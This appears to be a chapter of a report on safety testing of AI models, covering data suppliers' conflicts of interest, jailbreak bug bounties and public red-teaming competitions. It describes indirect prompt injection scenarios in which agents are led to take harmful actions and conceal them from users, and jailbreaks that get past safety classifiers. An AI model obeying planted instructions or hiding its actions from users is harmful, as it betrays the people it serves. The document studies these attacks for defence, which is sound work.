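Scale wrote the harm definitions for this test, though for less serious harms it aimed at the median position of model developers. Its graders may already have known those positions well. Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023) states that many leading developers had Scale's experts apply the developers' own safety criteria. Scale also observed that developers' requirements often overlapped but differed in small ways that made results inconsistent, and it gave this as a reason to build common tests. Common definitions make scores comparable, but they also make training data and tests more likely to omit the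 same harms.

### The same red team on both halves of FORTRESS

Scale's more recent safety test, FORTRESS (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), covers weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. The Scale Red Team and the SEAL Research Team are both co-authors of the paper. Expert red teamers wrote the public and private sets, and *FORTRESS* reports that they worked against a balanced selection of leading developers' models.

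Scale AI's FORTRESS contains more than 1,010 harmful prompts, of which 500 are public. The same people are documented as having written both the public and the private prompts, so a developer who trained on the public ones would be practising on the work of the private test's writers. FORTRESS may also overlap with the training data that Scale sells, but this is not documented.

Scale's leaderboard gives each model a single risk score. If it published separate scores for the public and private prompts, a much better score on the public ones would mean the model had probably trained on them. Equal scores would be only partly reassuring, because safety training data written by Scale could raise both.

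The grading is more independent than on the retired leaderboard, but not entirely. For each prompt, experts write four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful response would contain. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer the questions for every response, and the majority decides, so the red team's taste doesn't determine individual cases. But the experts still choose the questions, so a harmful detail they overlook won't count.

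Meta, whose Llama models appear on the leaderboard, also took a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. OpenAI then confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal, and its spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data. A list of Scale's customers would have missed its most important tie to a developer, Meta's investment.

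Scale has since brought its research on training and testing closer together. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) announced a research hub that extends SEAL's work and covers both evaluation methods and post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Scale also agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute in subjects that may include mathematics, reasoning and coding, so its dual role could affect government evaluations as well as its own leaderboards.

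### A simulation of shared annotators

There is little direct evidence that a supplier's graders favour its clients, because outsiders don't know who bought which data or who graded which answers. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) simulated the situation with language models instead of people. GPT-4o played the experts of one data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet those of another, and each answered 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, and had both copies respond to 805 other queries. GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better response to every query.

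When GPT-4o was the grader, it chose the model trained on GPT-4o's answers in 407 of 803 comparisons, or 50.7%. Claude chose it in 314, or 39.1%. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings, GPT-4o's choices put that model 7 points ahead of the other, and Claude's put it 81 points behind. Neither company had given its client any test question, so the gap came only from the graders' preferences.

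Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same 93 comparisons, divided by different totals, so the difference doesn't support their suggestion that the two models may judge differently. The experiment also can't show which judge was biased. The model trained on Claude's answers may really have been better, with GPT-4o overrating the model trained on its own answers. Or the two trained models may have been equally good, with Claude favoring the one trained on its answers.

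The simulation was also about general helpfulness, where taste matters more than in judging whether a response gives usable instructions for a crime. A team of people probably also has more varied tastes than a single model. So the result shows that a shared grader can distort a ranking without any leak, but it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in a safety test. Bansal and Maini say they do not see this distortion in SEAL's rankings.

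Truong and colleagues are harsher, writing that Scale's dual role "compromises test validation" because task patterns may overlap. They cite Bansal and Maini on annotator bias but do not measure any overlap, so their criticism adds little evidence.

### Other suppliers and the Mercor breach

Like Scale, Surge AI sells both services. It supplies labels for training and red-teams models for developers such as Anthropic, according to Sacra's investment research note *Surge Turns Vendors Into Safety Stack*. Sacra describes engineers turning the failures that red teamers find into new safeguards and training signals. The note does not establish whether Surge's staff or prompts are also used in outside tests of the same developers.

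The market for expert-made data depends heavily on a few firms. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* names Mercor, Surge AI and Turing as key suppliers. This concentration creates a security risk because a thief who breaks into one supplier could obtain several customers' training data and test items.

Mercor suffered such a break-in in 2026, after attackers planted malicious code in versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the attackers had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported in early April that the breach might have exposed sensitive company and user data.

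Mercor (2026) announced the end of its investigation on 25 June and said that the attack had affected sensitive information about a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers' information was also "very limited", because many customers run their projects on their own platforms. Mercor has not publicly mentioned safety tests or other evaluation material, so there is no confirmed theft of a hidden test. A theft could still have happened, because Mercor did not say that customers' information was unaffected, and it gave each customer its own findings privately.

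Meta stopped using Mercor after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor was not counting Meta.

An evaluator can reduce this risk by having writers enter prompts directly into its own system. If the supplier must hold copies, the contract can require it to delete them after delivery and to report any breach that might have involved them.

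### Why suppliers resist a complete separation

Bansal and Maini recommend the safest arrangement, which is to have one company supply training data and another run the tests. Suppliers can reply that there are too few good attackers for this. Scale AI's red teamers passed three rounds of interviews, which included take-home quizzes and live attempts to get harmful output from open models. They worked together on site, and Scale AI says they developed attacks that were mostly unavailable elsewhere. Much of their skill came from practice on leading models. Scale AI therefore calls itself "uniquely positioned" to solve the problems of model evaluation.

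This argument has some merit. The system in the earlier example fails on 10% of unfamiliar requests but only 6.4% of requests in a test with shared ancestry. If an independent but inexperienced team wrote easier prompts and found failures on only 4%, its result would be further from the truth.

But expertise is scarcer in some subjects than in others. MLCommons had more than 25 candidates to write ordinary harmful requests for AILuminate, so an evaluator buying that kind of prompt can probably turn away companies with conflicts of interest. Far fewer people can judge whether an answer about nerve agents is dangerous, so an evaluator may have to let some experts work on both training data and tests in that field, provided it records who did what.

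### Contract terms and outside checks

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" about their business with developers. To be useful, it should name owners and investors as well as clients, and give the period in which each client bought training data. Suppliers that have promised some clients confidentiality could still give the full list to the custodian. Readers would then know which scores to doubt, but not how much to adjust them.

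Bansal and Maini also point to the internal walls that financial firms must maintain between divisions with conflicting interests. A data supplier would have to separate its seed lists, rewriting tools and labelling guides as well as its staff. If only the managers are separate, both teams can draw on the same library without ever speaking to each other. Even with such walls, the company still has a reason to please its largest clients. The walls also do not cover a freelancer who writes training data for one supplier and test items for another.

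Exclusivity clauses vary in what they cover. MLCommons forbids its suppliers to license the same data to several parties. A stronger clause would also cover seeds, templates and close variants. It could also bar the writers from producing safety training data for any tested developer for, say, a year after delivery. The evaluator would have to pay for this, since the supplier would be giving up other work.

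An evaluator can enforce these terms only if it knows where each item came from. For every prompt, the supplier could record a code for the writer, the seed, any rewriting tool or language model, the version of the labelling guide, and earlier uses of related material. The evaluator could then calculate separate violation rates for related and unrelated items. The supplier would be keeping these records and has the most to lose if they reveal a problem, so someone should audit a sample against drafts and payment logs.

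A neutral party could check for overlap without showing either side the other's data. It would receive the hidden test from the custodian and the relevant training data from the supplier or developer, then report only how many test items had a close match. It should set the similarity threshold beforehand, because the threshold can determine how much overlap the check finds. In Golchin and Wetter's analysis, about 11% of AdvBench items count as unique at a threshold of 0.85, but over 85% do at 0.99.

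The checker would also need a baseline, since any two prompts about credit card fraud will resemble each other somewhat. Comparing the hidden test with an unrelated supplier's prompts on the same harms would show how much similarity comes from the subject alone. Developers may be reluctant to hand over training data, and the checker would become another organisation that could leak the test.

Scale announced in 2024 that it planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work, and Truong and colleagues still describe the review as planned. A reviewer who looked only at the prompts would miss errors that come from a shared labelling guide. To find those errors, the evaluator would need graders from another organisation to grade a sample of responses using their own written definition of harm, and would then need to examine the cases where they disagreed with the supplier's graders.

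## Collecting attacks through bug bounties

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report weaknesses in a product. Software companies use bounties for security flaws, and AI developers now use them for jailbreaks. Bounties could supply a hidden test set with the expert attacks that AILuminate lacks. But the developer usually runs the bounty, so it sees every attack before an outside evaluator could use it.

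### From scope to payment

The organiser first decides which product participants may attack and which failures count. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly offered money for universal jailbreaks, which get a system to answer many different harmful questions in one field, such as biological weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, requires the jailbreak to get answers to a set number of specific questions. The organiser then vets applicants, usually on their experience, and gives the chosen ones access.

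Participants submit their attacks with the system's responses, and adjudicators decide whether to pay. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic judged submissions in the first bounty for its classifiers, which filter inputs and outputs. A language model scored each response against key facts from the answers of a model without safeguards. A response passed if its score was at least half the average for that model's answers. For most of the programme, participants could retry once after learning which answers had passed.

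Participants will optimize for whatever the adjudicators measure. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mainly exploited the scoring method. As a result, many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers.

A developer that judges attacks on its own product also has a stake in the outcome. When a researcher reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the outputs.

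Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how much an attack offers beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it, which makes it harder to understate a finding's severity.

Outside judges can also ask for better evidence than a single success. At the DEF CON hacking convention in 2024, the AI Village ran a bounty on an open model with its own judging panel. A participant's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a top tier that required hundreds of samples to show a systematic flaw. The judges asked the eventual winner to expand a report from eight prompts to 20. Such a report is nearly a test because it estimates how often the system fails.

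A bounty's terms can also restrict what participants publish about their findings, what the developer does with their attacks, or both.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer a set of ten biology and chemistry questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and reviewed applications from others, who had to submit a track record and a 150-word plan. Testing began on 16 September 2025.

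OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with the list cut to five questions and the same $25,000 prize for the first success. Only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app was in scope. In both rounds, participants signed a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July but continued to cover GPT-5.6. OpenAI now accepts applications at any time, and participants still sign a non-disclosure agreement. The July announcement omits the earlier rule that only the first success earns the top reward, but it does not rule out such a limit.

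None of the three announcements reports how many people took part in an earlier round, how long they spent or whether anyone won. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the same day as the July terms, describes safeguard tests by four private red-teaming organisations and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), but its account of outside testing does not cover the bounty. OpenAI might have raised the prize because nobody had come close to winning, or because somebody had and it wanted to attract better attackers.

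### Anthropic's classifier bounties

Anthropic has published much more. Its first classifier bounty drew 800 applications, and Anthropic invited 405 people. About 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a combined 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

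Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions in enough detail to pass. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. But the prototype that participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to release.

Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it across more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000.

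Public participants had some help that a real attacker would lack. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced another invitation-only round in May, with up to $25,000 for attacks on unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants then moved on to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give results for four successive systems, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answers more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

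| Classifier system | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but a single finding is weak evidence that it is the strongest. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the challenge before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their scoring guides, and shifted money towards attacks that answered more questions.

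### Why the developer gets a fix list

According to OpenAI's system card, the company reproduces a reported jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models to check that the safeguards still stop them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it did this for GPT-6 Astra. This practice, known as regression testing, is sensible, but a perfect score shows only that the safeguards stop the attacks the developer already knew about.

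UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of its pre-launch testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A test made from the reported attacks could therefore show no failures even though the same testers still expected to break the system.

Bounty participants also reveal attacks that they never report, because every attempt goes through the developer's servers. Cunningham and colleagues tested new classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers. They chose only people whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other people's exchanges had been. Separating the data by person is a good precaution because it keeps one attacker's variations on an attack from appearing in both the training and test sets.

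Even so, Anthropic held the test and could tune its system to it. When the researchers combined pairs of classifiers, they chose the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate on those same exchanges, which they could not have done with a hidden test. Equal weights did nearly as well for the best combination, so the tuning probably made the result look only slightly better.

A non-disclosure agreement keeps attacks from the public, and so out of other developers' training data, but the developer running the bounty can still train on them unless the terms forbid it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic added explicit terms on storing and using participants' data, but don't say what those terms allow. An agreement as broad as OpenAI's would probably also stop participants from giving their attacks to an independent evaluator.

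Developers reuse bounty findings as test material. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Anthropic researchers assembled 28 attacks from the company's bounty, government red teams and academic papers to measure how much worse a model performs while jailbroken. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%.

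Familiar attacks are adequate for that question, because the attacks did not have to be new to the models. They are less suitable for measuring how well safeguards block attacks. Zhu and colleagues also measured this, using Anthropic's latest classifier and 25 harmful biology prompts. A few attacks got past the classifier more than half the time, while most almost never did, but Anthropic had already seen the attacks from its bounty.

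### What it means when nobody succeeds

A bounty that ends without a success still says something about the system. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest plausible success rate, we set this to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of exactly 1% would give only a 4.9% chance of 300 failures in a row. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

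None of the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production classifiers got answers to all eight questions, so the rule would put the success rate below 0.0015%. But those attempts were not independent. A participant who tries 500 variants of one idea may learn little from the last 499 beyond what the first showed.

A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's attempts. If 30 people make ten attempts each, with a correlation of 0.5, their 300 attempts count as 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent attempts, so the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. The limit would be higher still if all 30 people had learned from the same website.

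The success rate can also rise as participants learn. Suppose the 300,000 chats in Anthropic's public demo were spread evenly over the week. After five days without a winner, the rule would have put the chance of a winning chat below 0.0014%. In the last two days there were four winners in about 86,000 chats, or 0.0047%, more than three times that limit. Anthropic had also announced cash prizes on the third day, which probably made participants try harder.

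Finally, the limit applies only to attackers like those who took part. No bounty participant got the two-stage classifier to answer all eight questions, but expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The same seems to have happened to the production version. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. Zhu and colleagues, working outside the bounty, later ran an automated attack on three guarded models, including the one the production version protected. The attack got past Anthropic's latest classifier on 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts.

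### Who takes part and what they report

People choose to apply to a bounty, and the organiser then chooses among the applicants. People who want to publish their methods have a reason to avoid a strict non-disclosure agreement, and so do criminals who want to keep their methods to themselves. Fewer than half of those invited to Anthropic's first bounty became active. Some people seem to have wanted free use of the model. Cunningham and colleagues excluded users whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, and Anthropic stopped giving out general credits partly to prevent misuse.

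Prize rules affect which attacks these people look for and report. If only the first full success earns $25,000, someone who thinks a rival is ahead has little reason to continue. Someone whose attack works on four questions out of ten may not report it, because the organiser decides whether to pay for partial success. Others may delay reporting in the hope of a larger reward. Anyone who had kept a working jailbreak of GPT-5.5 until July 2026 could have hoped for twice the original reward, but would have risked someone else reporting it first or OpenAI fixing it.

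Payment thresholds also give participants a reason to stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants earned the reward for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and might have found stronger attacks if paid to continue. Anthropic later added a bonus for each especially detailed answer. Rules that make grading easier can also narrow the results. The DEF CON judges began to require English submissions because they struggled to grade Japanese and Korean ones, which excluded failures in other languages.

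The number of bounty reports is therefore a poor estimate of how many weaknesses a system has. Evaluators can still build a test from the reports, as long as they don't treat them as a random sample of attacks. Contests with live rankings change some of these incentives by rewarding many successes instead of one.

### Sending submissions to an outsider first

A bounty could supply attacks for a hidden test if an independent custodian received the submissions before the developer. The custodian would check each attack, group close variants together and pay the participants. It would then keep some randomly chosen groups for the test and send the rest to the developer. Participants would owe confidentiality to the custodian, so the developer could not use its own agreement to claim the attacks.

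The main obstacle is that the developer's logs record any attacks participants try on its servers, so the developer would have to give up access to the logs or agree not to use them. Participants could instead develop attacks on open models, and the custodian could try them on the real target later. This would keep the attacks secret until the test, but it would find fewer weaknesses specific to that target.

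Some outsiders already collect jailbreaks. One such organisation, 0DIN, reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) that it reran known attacks on successive Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though it lost access to Fable 5 before finishing. The drop is evidence of better protection against unfamiliar attacks only if Anthropic had not learned of these attacks in the meantime.

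A custodian would also need to rerun each attack on the old system before using it to judge a new one. Suppose an attack works on 30% of tries against the old system, and a participant reports it after one success. If it also works on 30% of tries against the new system, comparing that rate with the single reported success would falsely suggest a large improvement.

Keeping attacks secret leaves known weaknesses open longer. Suppose the custodian holds ten distinct attacks for six months, and each attack has a 2% chance per month of being independently discovered by someone hostile. On average, hostile people will have found about one of the ten by the end, when the developer could have fixed it months earlier. Ten attacks also make a weak test, because even if none worked on the next model, up to 26% of similar attacks might still succeed.

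With 60 attacks, that limit falls to about 5%, but the expected number of hostile discoveries rises to about seven. Testing after one month instead of six would cut that number to about one. The custodian could also report the most dangerous attacks immediately, but the hidden set would then contain only the milder ones.

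## Collecting attacks through public competitions

A public red-teaming competition pays many people for many successful attacks on several developers' models, whereas a bug bounty usually pays for a complete success against one developer's product. An outside organiser collects the competition's attacks and can keep the best ones to test later models. The security company Gray Swan has run the largest competitions of this kind on its website, the Arena.

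### From scenario to test item

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of one such competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The organisers first prepared 41 scenarios. In each, an AI agent is partway through an ordinary job, such as checking a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker controls part of what the agent reads. The attacker must make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply must also give the user no hint of what happened.

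Participants could attack 13 models, which appeared under false names. The website shuffled the names for each participant and preselected the first in alphabetical order, so neither a model's reputation nor its place in the list should have attracted extra attacks.

Each attempt targeted one model in one scenario. After seeing the agent's response, the participant could submit the attack for judging. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7. The organisers took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

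Dziemian and colleagues then removed duplicates, but only those that exactly matched another attack on the same model and scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted as new. This left 271,588 attempts by 464 people. Participants submitted 67,634 of them, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The paper calculates success rates as a share of attempts. Excluding four scenarios from a trial round, these range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

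The benchmark contains a sample of up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. The limit kept attacks on the weakest models from dominating the test. Based on the reported rates, participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,700 times and Opus 4.5 about 60 times, while the benchmark includes 344 of the attacks on Gemini and 44 of those on Opus.

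The results apply more to the models themselves than to finished products, because the organisers asked developers to turn off any additional filters. Most models also ran without extended reasoning, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming (ART) challenge was several times larger. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with 22 anonymous models, some not yet on the market, and 44 scenarios released in four waves. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it together with developers whose models were among the targets, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that participants could talk to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. An automated judge assessed attacks first, and participants could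 appeal to human experts at the UK institute or its American counterpart.

Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes from almost 2,000 participants, and paid $171,800 in prizes. These totals give a success rate of 3.4% per attempt, but Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7%. They divide by user sessions, which probably included several attempts each. Every model failed at least once in every scenario, which they report as a rate of 100%. Planted instructions worked far more often than direct requests (27.1% against 5.7%).

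The ART benchmark contains 4,700 successful attacks from the competition, filtered with a stricter judge and sampled at up to five for each combination of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840, so nearly every combination filled its quota, and each model must have supplied a similar number of attacks. The attacks were then run on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten.

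Zou and colleagues intended to maintain ART as a private leaderboard and update it through future competitions. The benchmark is still in use, but there seems to be no regularly updated public ranking. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, offers ART and the 2026 benchmark to developers who want to test a model before release. Anthropic has included a section on ART in one of its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Developers who report results this way decide what to publish and can keep a bad score private.

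Gray Swan has continued its competitions and announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026. It's unclear whether the company has used later competitions to replace any of the 4,700 attacks. Like Scale AI, it also sells products that help developers prepare for safety tests. One is an automated attacker trained on strategies from the Arena, so a customer could be practising against attacks similar to those in the benchmark.

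A developer's score depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. On a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The shortfall at 100 attempts suggests the model resisted nearly every attack in some scenarios and was fairly easy to beat in others.

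### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran all 2,679 attacks on the 13 original models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues found the same tendency in 2025.

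Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation may be that attacks differ in strength and models in how much they can withstand, so an attack strong enough for the best-defended model will beat most of the others too, whatever weakness it uses. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the transfer rates.

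Both explanations place models on a single scale of robustness, but a smaller experiment casts some doubt on that. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 was compromised least often, in 7.9% of contests, against 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when the researchers replayed the attacks that had beaten Opus, only 5 of 36 trials succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 3 of 36 against Gemini. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

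Nine of Opus's 25 failures came from one scenario about protecting a previous user's password, where the other two models failed only once each. The replays used just 12 attack sequences from Opus, and the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance, so they do not overturn the finding from the much larger arena. But they show that a model can be strong on average and still have a weakness that others lack.

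Many attacks also fail when repeated on the model they first worked against. In the 2026 arena, attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks, 67.2% of trials against the original target succeeded, compared with 11.8% of trials against other models.

We should expect some of this when attacks are selected because they succeeded once. Suppose participants try 1,000 weak attacks that each work 5% of the time and 50 strong ones that each work 90% of the time. On average, 50 weak attacks and 45 strong ones succeed, and all 95 go into the benchmark. On a second try, about 43 of them (45%) work, although the model has not changed. Dziemian and colleagues say it was impractical to run every attack in the competition more than once per model, but an organiser could repeat just the selected attacks several times and drop those that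 rarely work.

### How the mix of sources changes a newcomer's score

Because attacks from different models differ so much in strength, a newcomer's score depends on where the attacks came from. If a share w<sub>k</sub> of the attacks comes from source model k, and the newcomer fails on a fraction r<sub>k</sub> of them, then

measured rate = w<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>13</sub>r<sub>13</sub>

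In the 2026 benchmark, seven relatively weak models supplied 1,888 attacks, or 70%. Five stronger ones supplied 747, and Opus 4.5 supplied the remaining 44. Suppose a well-defended newcomer fails on 2% of the attacks from the weak models, 10% of those from the stronger ones and 50% of those from Opus. Its score could be any of these:

| Attacks in the test | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's actual mix | 5.0% |
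| Equal numbers from all 13 models | 8.8% |
| Only attacks from the seven weak models | 2.0% |
| Only attacks from Opus 4.5 | 50.0% |

None of these is the newcomer's true vulnerability, because real attackers don't choose their methods in any of these proportions. The mix of attacks can also change between versions of a benchmark. If the next competition has better-defended models, its successful attacks will probably be stronger, and an unchanged model will seem to have become worse. Reporting a separate rate for each source model would let readers see this.

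Models that took part in the competition are also at a disadvantage, because the benchmark includes attacks that people developed against them. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the attacks, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks developed against it worked again, so they account for at least 22 of these failures. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would be about 1.7% or less.

This disadvantage can make a successor look better than it is, but it is often too small to explain the whole improvement. Gemini 3 Pro, a newcomer, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 attacks that originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked again, removing them would have lowered its failure rate only to about 37%.

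Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Claude Opus 5 then did better, with attackers succeeding in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The improvement may well be real, but Gray Swan shares attack data with its partner developers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

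### Publishing the attacks or hiding the scenarios

Other organisers have published everything they collected. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security. Teams first built defences to stop a chatbot from revealing a secret, then tried to break one another's defences. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that the chatbots were still useful, and participants broke each one at least once. The participants had agreed in advance to let the organisers publish all the chats.

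Because the chats were published, readers can see how repetitive the attacks are. The 137,063 chats had only 40,878 distinct first messages. The 5,461 successful chats had 1,548 distinct first messages, each used in about 3.5 successful chats on average. Chats with the same first message could differ later, but counting all 5,461 successes as separate attacks would exaggerate the size of a test built from them.

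Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, did more to prevent repeated attacks. Their contest had 839 participants, who produced 208,095 distinct prompts while trying to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist that caught old attacks and close paraphrases of them, so participants in the second phase had to find new attacks. The organisers released the prompts, the platform and all the defences except a Microsoft filter, whose outputs they published instead.

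Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 32% of the time against Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In older tests, attacks on SecAlign had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that those tests are too easy. This is plausible, but the replayed attacks had almost certainly already worked in the contest, since fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish. Attacks that have worked against one model are more likely to work against another.

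Once published, these attacks are better suited to training models than to testing them. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest training models on the attacks they collected, and advise splitting the data by team and phase so that near-copies do not end up in both training and test sets. If these attacks rarely succeed against a model released after publication, that may be only because its developer used the data.

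Gray Swan publishes much less. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that the full dataset from the 2025 challenge has not been released. For the 2026 arena, the public can download the scenarios and judging tools, along with 95 attacks that beat Qwen but no proprietary model. The developers of those proprietary models would learn very little by practising on these attacks, because the organisers chose ones that had already failed against their models.

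Jain and colleagues hid the scenarios instead of the attacks. In March and April 2026 they ran Security Arena, a competition in which participants submitted programs that attacked or defended, all using the model gpt-oss-20b. Participants practised on ten development scenarios, in 93,291 recorded battles, while the organisers kept 21 others hidden for scoring. Tuning a program to the ten would help in the final only if the improvement carried over to new scenarios.

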